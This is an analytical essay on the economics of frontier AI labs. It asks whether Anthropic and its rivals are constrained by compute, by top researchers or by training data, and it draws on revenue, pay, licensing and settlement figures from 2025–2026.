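Several reports describe weaker demand for Anthropic's products. Hindustan Times' *Don’t expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon* (2026) reports that Meta and Microsoft, both very large customers, have been pushing staff towards in-house tools. Other firms have started to limit what their engineers spend on AI. Daily use of Codex, OpenAI's rival to Claude Code, has risen tenfold since early August. Understanding AI (2026) suggests that demand for Claude Code and Anthropic's other products may be nearly saturated.

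Codex's growth is hard to interpret because it includes both programmers who prefer Codex and those who switched after hitting a usage limit in Claude Code. Corporate spending limits are easier to interpret, because they would reduce use even if Anthropic had unlimited chips.

Anthropic's price cuts are the hardest evidence to reconcile with a shortage, because a seller with more customers than capacity would normally raise prices. Contractual discounts and price cuts on new models reduced third-quarter revenue by about $600 million, according to Nolan. Without them revenue would have grown by 52%, so they explain little of the slowdown. In September the company released models that it says cut the cost of a typical task by 25% to 40%. Part of that saving came from greater efficiency, and a model that needs fewer chips for each task lets a lab with limited capacity serve more customers at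 a lower price. But competition is the simpler explanation for discounts, and a company rationing its customers has little need to offer them.

Customer figures look strong but are weak evidence of demand over the summer. Net revenue retention, which tracks how existing customers' spending changes over time, was about 900% at the end of September, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). The number of customers who had spent at least $100,000 over the previous 12 months rose from 950 to 11,900 in a year. Both measures cover a long period that includes the spring boom, so they would still be high if demand had weakened in July.

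In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi offered another explanation, that Anthropic's models had fallen behind its rivals' in practical quality. He mentioned users' dislike of several releases, a data retention problem with the Fable model and a possible seasonal dip. He expected growth to recover after the release of Opus 5.5 in September. Annualised revenue then rose from about $71 billion at the end of September to $81 billion at the end of October, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B*. Three months at that monthly pace would give 48% growth, almost exactly the third-quarter rate.

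The October figures are therefore evidence against saturation, at least for now, but growth did not return to its spring rate. They also weaken the idea that capacity alone limited growth in the summer, unless a lot of new compute arrived in October. The filings don't report compute by month, so this can't be checked from them. Most likely, Anthropic was short of chips throughout, and the shortage held back growth less in the third quarter than in the second because some customers had found alternatives.

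Anthropic's contract with SpaceXAI may provide better evidence of whether it is short of compute. At full delivery, expected in December 2026, Anthropic will pay about $3.1 billion a month for Nvidia GPUs. It can end the contract on 90 days' notice once the initial periods end in January and March 2027. If demand still exceeds its computing capacity then, Anthropic will keep the contract unless its cheaper long-term capacity arrives first.

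## Pay of top AI researchers

Well-funded AI labs compete for researchers as well as chips. In the summer of 2025, offers to a few researchers rose to the level of professional athletes' pay. Freethink's *Silicon Valley has entered its superstar engineer era* compares them with the $450 million over ten years that the Kansas City Chiefs are paying the quarterback Patrick Mahomes. Such offers may indicate a shortage of researchers, but the best-known figures came from people with a stake in them, and pay can rise this high for other reasons.

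### Offers, retention awards and share-based pay

Meta set up a superintelligence group in mid-2025 and recruited from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and others. That June, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on a podcast that Meta was offering his staff signing bonuses of $100 million and even more in yearly pay. Altman was losing people to Meta, and citing a huge figure flattered those who stayed. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's technology chief, told employees that Altman was being dishonest, that only a few senior hires could expect such sums, and that the money was not a signing bonus. Lucas Beyer, who moved from OpenAI to Meta, called the $100 million bonus fake news. Nearly a year later, Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) still described the packages as alleged.

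The best-documented offer went to Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher. The New York Times reported that Meta offered him about $250 million over four years, of which he might receive as much as $100 million in the first. The average is about $62.5 million a year, so treating the first-year payment as his annual pay could overstate it by 60%, and treating the total as a salary would overstate it fourfold. First-year payments are often large because a new employer has to replace the shares that a recruit gives up by leaving.

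According to press reports in August 2025, OpenAI responded with two-year retention awards for about 1,000 employees, roughly a third of its staff. The most sought-after researchers were to get several million dollars each, and engineers typically hundreds of thousands. The Wall Street Journal later put OpenAI's share-based pay in 2025 at about $1.5 million per employee, using figures the company had given investors.

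Anthropic's figures come from its share prospectus. Its share-based pay expense was $2.2 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $286 million a year earlier, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus*. The company had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, about 170% more than a year before, Financial Express reports. If headcount grew at a steady rate between those dates, it averaged about 3,200 in the first half of 2026, and share-based pay was roughly $690,000 per employee for those six months, or $1.4 million a year.

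That figure is too low in one respect, because the $2.2 billion excludes restricted stock units. These are shares promised to employees who stay long enough and, at Anthropic, received only once the company's share listing takes effect. Had the listing happened on 30 June, Anthropic would have recorded another $2.9 billion in expense at once. Some of that relates to work done in 2025, but if all of it belonged to the first half of 2026, share-based pay would have run at about $3.2 million per employee a year. The true rate lies between the two figures, unless the $2.2 billion includes one-off items. It may, because Anthropic counted part of what its founders received in a 2025 share buyback as pay, and the 2026 expense could include similar gains.

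| Payment | Amount per person per year | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's alleged signing bonuses | $100 million, plus yearly pay | Altman's claim, which Meta disputed |
| Meta's offer to Deitke | $62.5 million on average; up to $100 million in the first year | Press report |
| OpenAI's largest retention awards | A few million dollars, for two years | Press reports |
| OpenAI's share-based pay, all staff, 2025 | About $1.5 million | Press report of figures given to investors |
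| Anthropic's share-based pay, all staff, first half of 2026 | About $1.4 million to $3.2 million | Prospectus, with headcount estimated |

The two company averages cover all employees, from researchers to sales staff, and do not show how pay was distributed among them. They are still much more reliable than the figures for individual researchers.

### The case that researchers are scarce

The market for top AI researchers shows most of the signals that Hausmann and his co-workers look for. Pay is high, and labs go to great lengths to get around the shortage. Meta paid about $14 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a data-labelling company, in a deal that brought over Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead Meta's new group. OpenAI paid a third of its workforce extra to stay, which suggests that it feared losing more than a few top researchers.

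The supply of such people also responds slowly to pay, because they learn to train frontier models at a few labs, on clusters that universities do not have. A lab can hire them from a rival within a week by offering more money, but developing more people with this experience takes years.

The gap between industry and academic pay was widening long before 2025, so one company's recruiting drive is unlikely to explain it. Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues linked publication records to American census data on employers and followed 42,000 AI researchers over two decades. The top 1% of industry scientists who publish now earn $1.5 million a year more than comparable academics, five times the gap in 2001. As the gap grew, researchers became more concentrated in large, established firms.

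These facts show that some researchers are worth a great deal to the labs. But the very best can be highly paid even when researchers in general are plentiful, so the facts do not show that adding researchers would speed up research the most.

### Small differences in ability, large differences in pay

The economist Sherwin Rosen called this the superstar effect, and Epoch AI applies it to AI. It occurs when one person's work can reach a large market and several lesser performers cannot replace a better one. At the 2012 Olympics, Usain Bolt won the 100 metres by 0.12 seconds but got far more attention and reward than the runner-up, and a team of slower sprinters could not have replaced him.

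The number of people a worker's output reaches is enough on its own to visibly affect how unequal pay is within an occupation. In the US, an actor at the 90th percentile earns 4.2 times as much as the median actor, while a truck driver at the 90th percentile earns 1.4 times as much as the median driver. An AI researcher's work reaches more people than most actors' work does, since a few models serve almost a billion ChatGPT users.

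Epoch AI's argument for the second condition relies on a shortage of compute. Labs can run only so many large experiments, and hiring more researchers doesn't change that. Suppose a lab has the chips for ten experiments at a time. A star learns something useful from three of them, and a very good researcher from two. A second very good researcher adds little, because the two would mostly learn the same things.

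If the lab instead has chips for fifteen experiments, the very good researcher, at the same success rate, learns three things and matches what the star achieved with ten. Hiring the star instead is therefore worth about as much to the lab as the chips for five more experiments, minus the difference in salary. That amount rises when chips become more expensive or impossible to get. We should therefore expect a lab that is short of compute to offer extremely high pay to people who choose experiments well.

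The same logic limits how many stars a lab needs. Epoch AI points to a model by Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty in which researchers look for ideas independently and find them in proportion to how many remain. In that model, the value of one more researcher of a given quality falls exponentially as the lab adds more. The fall would be slower if researchers coordinated or thought differently from one another.

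Pay is a poor guide to how much better the top AI researchers are than their colleagues. Epoch AI estimates that they earn over $30 million a year, while most of their colleagues at frontier labs earn about $1 million. If ability explained the whole gap, AI systems that matched the top researchers would speed up research far more than systems that matched average ones. The difference would be smaller if much of the gap comes from the superstar effect, in which small differences in ability lead to large differences in pay. No one has a good measure of researcher quality, since existing tests use small, isolated tasks rather than long projects with many people.

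### Pay and the compute a researcher directs

A researcher's judgement is worth more when it guides the use of more chips. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic spent at least $5.93 billion on compute for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026, an annual rate of about $11.9 billion. A researcher whose ideas made that compute 1% more productive would be worth about $119 million a year to the company. An improvement of just over half a percent would cover Deitke's average pay of $62.5 million a year.

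In the first half of 2025, the same category cost at least $1.20 billion, an annual rate of $2.4 billion, so a 1% improvement was worth only $24 million a year. The value of a researcher who could make that improvement rose fivefold in a year, although the researcher was no better and the number of such people need not have changed.

A lab can pay less than the full $119 million because it only has to beat the next-highest bidder, whose offer depends on how much compute it has for the researcher to direct. If the second lab spends $6 billion a year on research compute, the same 1% is worth $60 million there, and pay will settle somewhere between $60 million and $119 million. Extreme pay therefore requires at least two labs with very large compute budgets, which is roughly what the AI industry had by mid-2025.

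The calculation assumes that a researcher's ideas spread through the whole lab. Based on estimated headcount, Anthropic's research and internal compute came to about $3.7 million a year per employee in the first half of 2026, up from about $2.0 million in the first half of 2025. Anthropic does not publish how many of its staff are researchers, but if a quarter are, each directs about $15 million of compute a year. Making only that compute 1% more productive would be worth $150,000, less than an ordinary engineer's salary. Nobody has measured what one person adds to a lab, and the 1% is an assumption, but pay in the tens of millions makes sense only for people whose methods others adopt.

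If the pay of top researchers and spending on research compute both rise fivefold, researchers have become more valuable because their judgement guides the use of more compute. But a dollar spent on them still yields about as much, relative to a dollar spent on chips, as it did before. Better evidence of a growing shortage of researchers would be pay rising faster than the compute each one directs, or labs being unable to fill posts at the going rate.

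Higher compute spending can raise the value of a 1% compute saving in two ways. If a lab buys more chips, each good idea applies to more experiments. If it pays more for the same chips, the saving is worth more only because chips are scarce. When chips are rationed, the saving is worth even more than the lab's accounts show. In the earlier example of a lab that could not buy all the compute it wanted, a chip-hour that cost $2 was worth $6. If Anthropic valued its research compute at three times what it paid, a 1% improvement would be worth about $356 million.

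Which companies bid for top researchers also helps tell these cases apart. If talented researchers could easily replace chips, companies with few chips would have the strongest reason to offer them high pay. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Yet the record offers came from Meta, one of the world's largest buyers of chips. That suggests top researchers and compute are worth most together. The evidence isn't conclusive, because companies with little compute usually have little money too.

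### Buying a rival's knowledge, or weakening the rival

Epoch AI notes that top researchers know the results of expensive experiments that competitors have not run. If a lab plans to spend $200 million testing a training method, a recruit who knows from a previous job that the method fails can save the lab that money, and doing so takes no special talent. Labs are not supposed to use a competitor's trade secrets, but it is hard to stop people from avoiding ideas they have seen fail.

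The idea that labs pay for rivals' secrets has become more plausible as AI research has become more secretive. Akcigit and colleagues found that researchers who move to industry publish less and patent more, so more of what they learn stays with them and their employer. A premium for secrets should go mainly to people who have just left a leading lab, and it should fade within a year or two as methods change. Large first-year payments fit that pattern, but they could also replace shares that researchers forfeit when they leave. Deitke's offer does not fit, because he had left a doctoral programme and co-founded a startup, so he had no frontier lab's secrets to bring.

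A lab may also gain when its competitor loses someone. Suppose a researcher adds one point to the measured capability of whichever lab employs them. If they move to a close rival, one lab loses a point and the other gains one, so the gap between them changes by two. In a race where only the lead matters, the hiring lab would pay up to twice what the researcher adds to its own work, and the current employer would pay as much to keep them. According to Freethink, film studios similarly pay for contracts that stop stars from working elsewhere, even when the studios have no film for them to make.

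Pay of this kind does not raise the industry's total output, apart from any gain when people move to a lab that can use them better. Epoch AI compares it to high-frequency traders spending fortunes to execute a trade slightly faster than their competitors. Such pay reflects how intensely labs compete for talent, and that competition can intensify even when talent is no scarcer than before.

Outsiders can't measure how much such motives affect pay, because a lab that hires someone gets their skills, their knowledge and the damage to its rival all at once. Retention awards give some indication. An employer already has the person's knowledge, so what it pays to keep them reflects their future work and the harm of their joining a competitor. OpenAI's awards to top researchers were reportedly worth a few million dollars, far less than Meta's reported offers, partly because OpenAI's staff already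 held valuable shares.

### Awards that grow with the company's valuation

Pay in shares can grow enormously in value after the employer has agreed to it. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* describes a grant of 1,717,000 restricted stock units in June 2025 to Dario Amodei, a founder of Anthropic and its chief executive. Although he was not hired as a researcher, a researcher's share award would grow in value in the same way.

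| Date | Price per share | Value of the June 2025 grant |
|---|---|---|
| Grant, June 2025 | $5.39 | $9.26 million |
| End of 2025 | $17.66 | $30.3 million |
| Staff share sale, April 2026 | $25.91 | $44.5 million |
| Assumed price at listing | $74 | $127 million |

Anthropic agreed to pay about $9 million in a share grant. If shares list at $74, press accounts could fairly describe that grant as worth $127 million. The April price comes from IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*, and the assumed listing price comes from Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*.

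Reported pay can also understate compensation. Krishna Rao, Anthropic's finance chief, had reported pay of $720,250 for 2025. That figure excludes the gain on options he received when he joined in 2024. At the end of 2025, the options he could not yet exercise were worth about $134 million more than their exercise price.

Anthropic's valuation rose from $61.5 billion in March 2025 to $965 billion in May 2026, according to Sacra's *Anthropic*. At the end of June 2026, staff options were worth $98.2 billion more than their exercise prices. Divided evenly among the 5,300 employees, that would be about $18.5 million each, but founders and early staff probably hold much of it, and some holders may have left. Most of this wealth reflects investors' changing expectations of AI profits and is weak evidence of how scarce researchers were in 2026.

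This objection applies less to Meta's offers, because Meta's shares have a market price and did not later rise comparably. Its packages are therefore closer to a true price for talent, to the extent that their reported terms are correct.

Valuations can still drive up what Meta and other employers have to offer. An Anthropic employee who leaves loses any unvested shares, so a competitor has to match them. If those shares triple in value, recruiting that person becomes more expensive even though their skills are no rarer. Employers also have to compete with investors when those investors are willing to put large sums into startups founded by researchers. Schwarz (2026) forecast what startups founded by prominent researchers, such as OpenAI's Noam Brown, would be worth.

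By late 2026, Anthropic's staff were close to being able to sell much more of their stock. In 2025 the company had let employees with at least two years' service sell up to 20% of their shares, capped at $2 million each, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. In April 2026 it completed a purchase of $4.66 billion of shares from current and former staff and other holders. Once the company lists, eligible staff may sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first trading day and a further 35% after its annual results. Employees who have become rich have less reason to stay, so Anthropic may need new awards to keep them. At the end of June it had yet to expense $23.7 billion in restricted stock units, which it will do over an average of about 2.1 years.

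### Hiring below the top

Anthropic's growth gives little sign that labs struggle to hire ordinary researchers, as they would if researchers in general were scarce. It had about 940 employees at the end of 2024 and added some 4,400 over the next 21 months. Not all of these are researchers, but a company that cannot find qualified people does not usually grow this fast.

Job postings give some idea of what the new staff do. Denain and Hutcheson (2026), in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, counted the open roles at leading labs in early March 2026. Research made up 12% of them at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI. Sales and related roles made up 31% and 28%, up from 17% and 18% a year earlier. Technical jobs that help customers put AI to use grew fastest.

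Research's share of a lab's job openings can mislead, because it falls when the lab recruits more salespeople, even if the lab wants just as many researchers. OpenAI's 21 open chip-design roles were 3% of its total, which implies about 700 openings. About 50 of those were in research, a small number for a company that pays so much to keep the researchers it has.

OpenAI had nearly half as many openings for designing its own chips as for research. Anthropic had no openings for chip designers in March. But by November it had a 15-person team working on a custom chip, according to a report by The Information that Sacra cites. Both efforts are consistent with a shortage of compute.

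The Anthropic example also shows how much job pages can miss. Denain and Hutcheson caution that a single advertisement may lead to ten hires or none. Advertisements also show the roles a company wants to fill rather than the staff it has. Labs probably recruit senior researchers through direct approaches, so jobs for the most sought-after people are the least likely to be listed. The number of openings is therefore weak evidence about top researchers and somewhat better evidence about other staff.

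Ordinary researchers at frontier labs are also very well paid, and their pay has probably risen. Anthropic's recorded share-based pay per employee roughly tripled between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, from about $0.5 million to $1.4 million a year, while its research and internal compute per employee rose by about 85%. This does not necessarily mean that staff became more expensive relative to compute. The pay figure also covers sales staff, executives and possibly buyback gains, and Anthropic's valuation rose sixfold between its funding rounds of March 2025 and February 2026. If new recruits received stakes even half as large as earlier ones did, the rising share price would account for the whole increase in pay.

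In a general shortage of researchers, pay would rise at every level, vacancies would stay open, and training programmes and easier immigration would speed up research. If stars are very expensive while ordinary recruits are plentiful, the shortage may be only of the best judgement. In that case, hiring additional ordinary researchers mostly lengthens the queue for chips, and labs pay stars to choose which of the waiting experiments to run.

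A few extreme salaries are also a poor guide to the price of research labour as a whole. Ten packages like Deitke's would cost $625 million a year, about 5% of Anthropic's annual spending on research and internal compute. The wage in the first section's spending rule should be the average cost of a researcher, because using the offers from the headlines would make labour look tens of times more expensive than it is.

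OpenAI's retention awards are the main evidence against this reading, since they went to about a third of its workforce. A company worried only about its best 50 researchers would not have needed to pay 1,000 people. However, competitors were approaching OpenAI's staff at the time, and the engineers who received awards already knew its systems. Replacing such people takes time even when there are plenty of qualified applicants.

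### What AI agents should do to pay

AI agents that carry out research tasks should lower pay first for researchers whose work they can do, while stars keep their advantage for longer. In the example of ten experiments, suppose an agent learns two things, as many as the very good researcher. The lab no longer needs to pay a high salary for that level of judgement, but the star still learns a third thing. If agents then match the star, the star's premium disappears too.

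Until agents reach that point, they may raise top pay further. One person with many agents can direct more experiments, and the agents use compute, so choosing experiments well becomes more valuable. Epoch AI expects this to strengthen the superstar effect, particularly for people with strong research intuition and years of management experience, and suggests that $100 million a year may not be enough for them.

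According to Mint, Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September 2026, and that its average engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. The amount of code is an unreliable measure of research output, since agents can write a lot of code that adds little. Anthropic's revenue per employee rose from $1.4 million to $6.6 million in a year, but rising demand for its products explains much of that.

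Anthropic increased its headcount by 170% over the year in which agents took over most of its coding, although it should be hiring less if agents were already replacing staff. Agents may make each employee more valuable, or the company's sales may just have grown faster than agents could save labour. Research's small share of job openings could also reflect agents doing more of the work, but the figures date from March and there is no earlier count to compare them with.

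No published pay data separate these effects. A fall in the pay of junior research engineers relative to senior ones, at the same lab and in the same kind of award, would be the clearest sign that agents were replacing ordinary research work. Average share-based pay can't show this, because rising share prices and changes in the mix of jobs would hide it. Nor can the long rise in top industry pay since 2001, since most of it came before agents could do research tasks.

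## Prices paid for training data

Labs pay to license existing text, images and code, to settle claims from copyright holders whose work they copied without permission, and to have people make new data. The new data includes answers and ratings from specialists, as well as simulated workplaces, called environments, where a model practises a task. A program scores the result, and labs use the scores for reinforcement learning.

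Only the price of new data works like chip rent or a salary, because an hour that an expert spends producing data goes to a single buyer, while an archive can be sold to many. A settlement covers something the lab has already done.

### Licences for existing work

| Buyer and seller | Price | Term | What the buyer gets | Share of a year's compute bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and News Corp, 2024 | Over $250 million | Five years | News content | About 1% at most |
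| Google and Reddit, 2024 | About $60 million a year | Undisclosed | Users' posts, including new ones | About 1.3% at most |
| Amazon and the New York Times, 2025 | $20–25 million a year | Undisclosed | News content for AI products | About 0.5% at most |
| Meta and News Corp, 2026 | Up to $50 million a year | At least three years | Current articles for AI products; archives for training | About 1% at most |
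| Google and CNN, October 2026 | Undisclosed | Several years | Content for experimental AI features | – |
| Meta and Condé Nast, November 2026 | Undisclosed | Several years | Magazine content | – |
| Anthropic and book authors, agreed in 2025 | $1.5 billion | Instalments, to September 2027 at the latest | Release from claims over pirated copies | 32% at the rate of early 2025; 8% of the first nine months of 2026 |

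The News Corp terms come from The Decoder's *Meta signs multi-year AI deal with News Corp*, the New York Times price from BestMediaInfo's *Meta secures News Corp content in AI deal*, and the Reddit price from press reports in early 2024.

OpenAI, Meta, Google and Amazon don't publish their compute spending, so the last column uses Anthropic's instead. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic spent $2.33 billion in the first half of 2025, or about $4.7 billion a year. The other four companies almost certainly spend more, so the percentages for their deals are upper limits.

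Many licences have no public price. Meta signed seven publishers in December 2025 without disclosing terms, according to Digiday's *Meta enters AI licensing fray*. One of them, People Inc., describes its contract as "all-you-can-eat" access for a flat fee. It reported $52.7 million of "licensing and other" revenue for the third quarter of 2026, but that figure includes revenue from Apple News as well as Meta, according to Digiday's *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta*. For images, Shutterstock signed a six-year agreement in 2023 to supply OpenAI with training data. Labs have less reason to pay for code, since much public code carries licences that let anyone reuse it.

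These sums are small next to any large lab's compute bill. Low spending alone does not rule out a shortage, but a lab short of this kind of text would pay extra for exclusive rights, which publishers have not sold. News Corp has licensed its content to both OpenAI and Meta, CNN has deals with Meta and Google, and Condé Nast has deals with OpenAI, Amazon and Meta.

### What determines the price of a licence

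Sharing an archive with one more lab costs a publisher almost nothing, apart from any readers it loses to the lab's chatbot. If the archive is worth $200 million a year to the lab, any annual price between roughly zero and $200 million leaves both sides better off, and the final price depends on how well each side bargains. A price of $50 million a year would therefore be compatible with an archive worth $60 million or $500 million a year to the lab.

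The price of a licence also depends on the lab's option to train on the text without permission and risk a lawsuit. A lab that sees a one in five chance of losing $250 million in court would pay up to $50 million to avoid that risk, even if the text hardly improved its models.

Court rulings can change licence prices without changing how much data exists. In June 2025 federal judge William Alsup ruled that training on books was fair use, which American copyright law allows without the owner's permission (Los Angeles Times, *Judge approves Anthropic's $1.5-billion settlement with authors*, 2026). The ruling does not bind other courts, but it gives labs a reason to pay less for training rights. Labs still have to get paywalled articles and today's news from publishers, however.

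Much of the money now pays for access to articles that AI products use to answer users' questions. OpenAI's 2025 agreement with the Washington Post lets ChatGPT show summaries, quotations and links, and the announcement did not mention training, according to Digiday's *A timeline of the major deals between publishers and AI tech companies*. CNN did not say whether its deal with Google includes training rights, TheWrap's *CNN Strikes Multiyear AI Content Deal With Google* reports. David Buttle, a consultant to publishers, calls the use of articles to answer questions the "acute issue" for the news business. He thinks Meta wants journalism about products for Muse, its personal assistant. These fees are a cost of serving customers, and they would rise with the number of users even if research needed no more text.

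How publishers organise also affects the price. In November 2026 Yahoo became the first company to buy a blanket licence from the Internet Licensing Collective, a group of publishers that ties its fee to the licensee's revenue. Digiday's *Yahoo becomes first licensee of ‘Spotify-like’ collective AI content licensing model* reports an estimate by Mather Economics, an analytics firm for publishers, that collective licensing could bring in 15% to 35% of AI companies' revenue. On Anthropic's revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, that would be $2.4 billion to $5.7 billion, or 27% to 64% of what it spent on compute. Mather's clients would gain from such fees, so the estimate is probably too high. If publishers did win payments on that scale, data's share of lab spending would jump even though text had not become scarcer.

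### The authors' settlement

Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement is the largest known payment in the table, but the company received no data in return. Judge Alsup had found that training on books was legal but that Anthropic broke the law by downloading millions of them from pirate libraries. The settlement covers more than 482,000 of those books at about $3,000 each, according to the Associated Press's *Judge Approves a $1.5B Anthropic Settlement Over Books Used to Train Claude* (2026). Anthropic must destroy the pirated copies. Authors can still sue over text that its models produce or over future conduct, according to Qazinform's *Anthropic to pay $1.5B to authors and creators over AI training*.

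Legal risk can explain the price of $3,000 a book. It is roughly four times the $750 minimum that American law sets per work for ordinary infringement, and the maximum for deliberate infringement is $150,000. For 482,000 books, a court could have awarded between about $360 million and $72 billion. A company facing that range has good reason to settle for $1.5 billion, whether or not the books were useful.

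Getting the same text legally costs far less. Thubron reports in *Anthropic's landmark $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors wins final court approval* that Anthropic also bought millions of printed books, cut off their bindings and scanned the pages, which Alsup allowed. If buying and scanning a used copy cost $20, a guess that is probably high for bulk purchases, the 482,000 books would have cost under $10 million. The $1.5 billion settlement for taking them is about 150 times that amount.

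The timing of the payments also has little to do with Anthropic's need for data. Anthropic paid $450 million in August 2026 and owes another $450 million by September 2027 or within 30 days of a qualifying funding event under the agreement, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026). The later payment is 30% of the total. Faisal's *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Copyright Payout Begins* (2026) gives the same share, reporting that authors received their first $2,203.56 a book in late November and will get the remaining 30% after Anthropic's last deposit. Faisal links that deposit to the company's share listing. A researcher reading Anthropic's accounts could mistake these instalments for a surge in demand for books.

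More such payments may follow. Music publishers led by Concord are suing Anthropic over 21,231 works, and AllMind calculates maximum damages of $3.18 billion. Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell filed their own suit in August 2026.

### New data from experts

Companies such as Mercor, Surge AI, Scale AI and Handshake AI sell newly made data to labs. Mercor recruits engineers, lawyers, doctors and other specialists, who write difficult problems, rate a model's answers and explain what a good answer would contain. Its customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google (Dina, 2026, *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*). An outsider can learn more about scarcity from the price of this work than from a licence fee.

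Mercor's revenue was $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from companies that build foundation models, according to 茄子 (2026), *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*. The article says this was 70% more than a year earlier and more than in all of 2025. Both can be true only if revenue fell by at least 30% in the second half of 2025, which is unlikely for a company whose valuation reached $10 billion that October. The 70% may instead be growth over the previous six months.

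Mercor's annualized revenue reached $2 billion by July, double the rate four months earlier, according to Outlook Business' *AI Training Startup Mercor Aims to Double Valuation to $20 Bn*. According to press reports, Surge AI's 2024 revenue was over $1 billion and Scale AI's was about $870 million.

These suppliers are large businesses, but labs spend far more on compute. Mercor's sales to all model developers in the first half of 2026 came to about $560 million, or 6% of Anthropic's compute bill alone. If all the suppliers together billed labs $5 billion in 2026, two and a half times Mercor's mid-year rate, that would be a fifth of Anthropic's compute spending, which ran at $25 billion a year between January and September.

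Spending on expert data also seems to have grown about as fast as spending on compute. Anthropic's compute bill roughly tripled between the first and third quarters of 2026, doubling about every four months, the same pace as Mercor's sales. If expert data had been getting scarcer relative to compute and were hard to replace, its share of spending should have risen. The comparison covers only one supplier and one lab, and part of Mercor's growth came from customers other than the big labs or from business taken from competitors. Mercor expects its growth to slow, with sales reaching an annual rate of $2.8 billion by the end of 2026.

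Hourly pay is a more direct measure. In October 2025 Mercor said that its experts earned more than $85 an hour on average. That would be about $170,000 for a full working year, which is ordinary pay for an American professional and far below what labs offer top researchers. A survey of rates in 2023 found $1 to $50 an hour for labelling work of all kinds, but most of the difference probably reflects a shift toward experts, such as doctors reviewing diagnoses, who were always paid more than people drawing boxes around cars.

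Specialists' share of what labs pay Mercor has shrunk, which suggests that specialists are not hard to find. After direct costs, mostly contractors' pay, Mercor kept 27% of its revenue in 2025 and 33% in the second quarter of 2026. It has told investors to expect 46% next year and 56% in 2030, but those figures are hopes from a fundraising document. The increase so far happened while Mercor was doubling its purchases of experts' time, when a tight labour market would have pushed the contractors' share up. A shift towards products that need less labour, such as environments, could also have raised the margin.

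Mercor now pays contractors over $4 million a day, up from about $1.5 million in October 2025. At $85 an hour, that is about 47,000 hours of work a day. Mercor has expanded this fast without lowering its margin, so it has not run out of people to hire.

Meta suspended its work with Mercor indefinitely after a security breach in March 2026 and had not resumed it by July. This fits the view that expert data is not the scarcest input, since a lab that lacked it above all else would find it hard to drop a major supplier for months. Meta owns 49% of Scale AI and could get similar data there, but ready substitutes are themselves a sign that expert data is not very scarce.

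Mercor's chief executive disagrees, writing in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that demand for specialised knowledge "compounds" as models become more capable (Foody, 2026). He had a financial interest in saying so, since he was announcing a $750 million fundraising at a valuation of $20 billion, but the argument has some merit. When a model can already answer most questions that a good lawyer would think of, finding a question that teaches it something takes a better lawyer and more time. The price of a useful example can then rise even if the hourly rate stays the same. Suppliers bill by the hour or the project and publish neither the number of examples nor how much each one helped, so the figures above would not show this kind of scarcity.

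Some data may also be scarce because nobody sells it. Foody argues that company records, which outsiders rarely see, give the best picture of valuable work. If a hospital or bank refuses to share its files, they have no market price, and a lab's accounts show no spending on them even if the lab would pay a great deal. Labs may buy experts' time partly to get around this, since a former banker can recreate from memory the kind of task that the bank keeps private.

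### Task environments

An environment might be a copy of an accounting program, with a set of invoices to reconcile and a script that checks the result. Mercor bought Deeptune, a startup that designs environments, in July 2026.

In September 2025 the press reported that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. That would equal about 6% of the company's annual compute spending at its early 2026 rate. Whether Anthropic spent the money is not public, and its published accounts do not separate data from other research costs.

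Training on an environment takes much more compute than training on a page of text. If an expert spends ten hours building a task at $85 an hour, and the supplier keeps a third of what it charges, the lab pays $1,275. If the model then makes 2,000 attempts, each taking a quarter of a GPU-hour at $4 an hour, the attempts cost $2,000, more than the task itself. A lab with a large budget for environments therefore also needs more chips, and a lab short of chips would have to make fewer attempts or leave tasks unused. If GPU rents doubled, the lab would probably want fewer new environments.

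A finished environment, unlike an expert's hour, can be sold to several labs, so its price can fall well below the cost of making it if enough labs buy. A lab that demands exclusive use has to cover the whole cost. The price of an exclusive environment would therefore be better evidence of scarcity than the price of a shared one, but suppliers rarely publish either.

### The cost of paying everyone who wrote the text

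Almost all the text that labs use for pre-training came from people they did not pay. *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* (Kandpal and Raffel, 2025) estimates what it would cost to hire people to write that text from scratch for 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024.

One study estimated what it would cost to pay people to write each model's training data. It took the approximate number of words in the data and assumed that a worker types 30 words a minute without stopping to think and earns $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries. At that rate, 1,000 words cost about $2.14 and a trillion words about $2.1 billion. The study then compared the total with an existing estimate of each model's training cost, which covered hardware and energy and, for some models, staff.

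Kandpal and Raffel estimated that data would cost at least ten times as much as training for every model they examined. The ratio was 300 for GPT-4. For the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 it was 6,000, well above the range of 10 to 1,000 in the paper's summary. Several recent datasets would have cost over $10 billion. For eight of the ten companies examined, data would cost more than 10% of annual revenue, and for three it would cost more than their entire annual revenue.

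The assumptions about speed and pay are deliberately low. They imply that the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, with 40 million words, would cost $85,560 to write. Its publisher spent $32 million on the fifteenth edition before printing, almost 400 times as much, which puts careful writing at about 80 cents a word. At that price, Anthropic's entire compute bill for the first nine months of 2026 would buy about 24 billion words, while recent models train on trillions.

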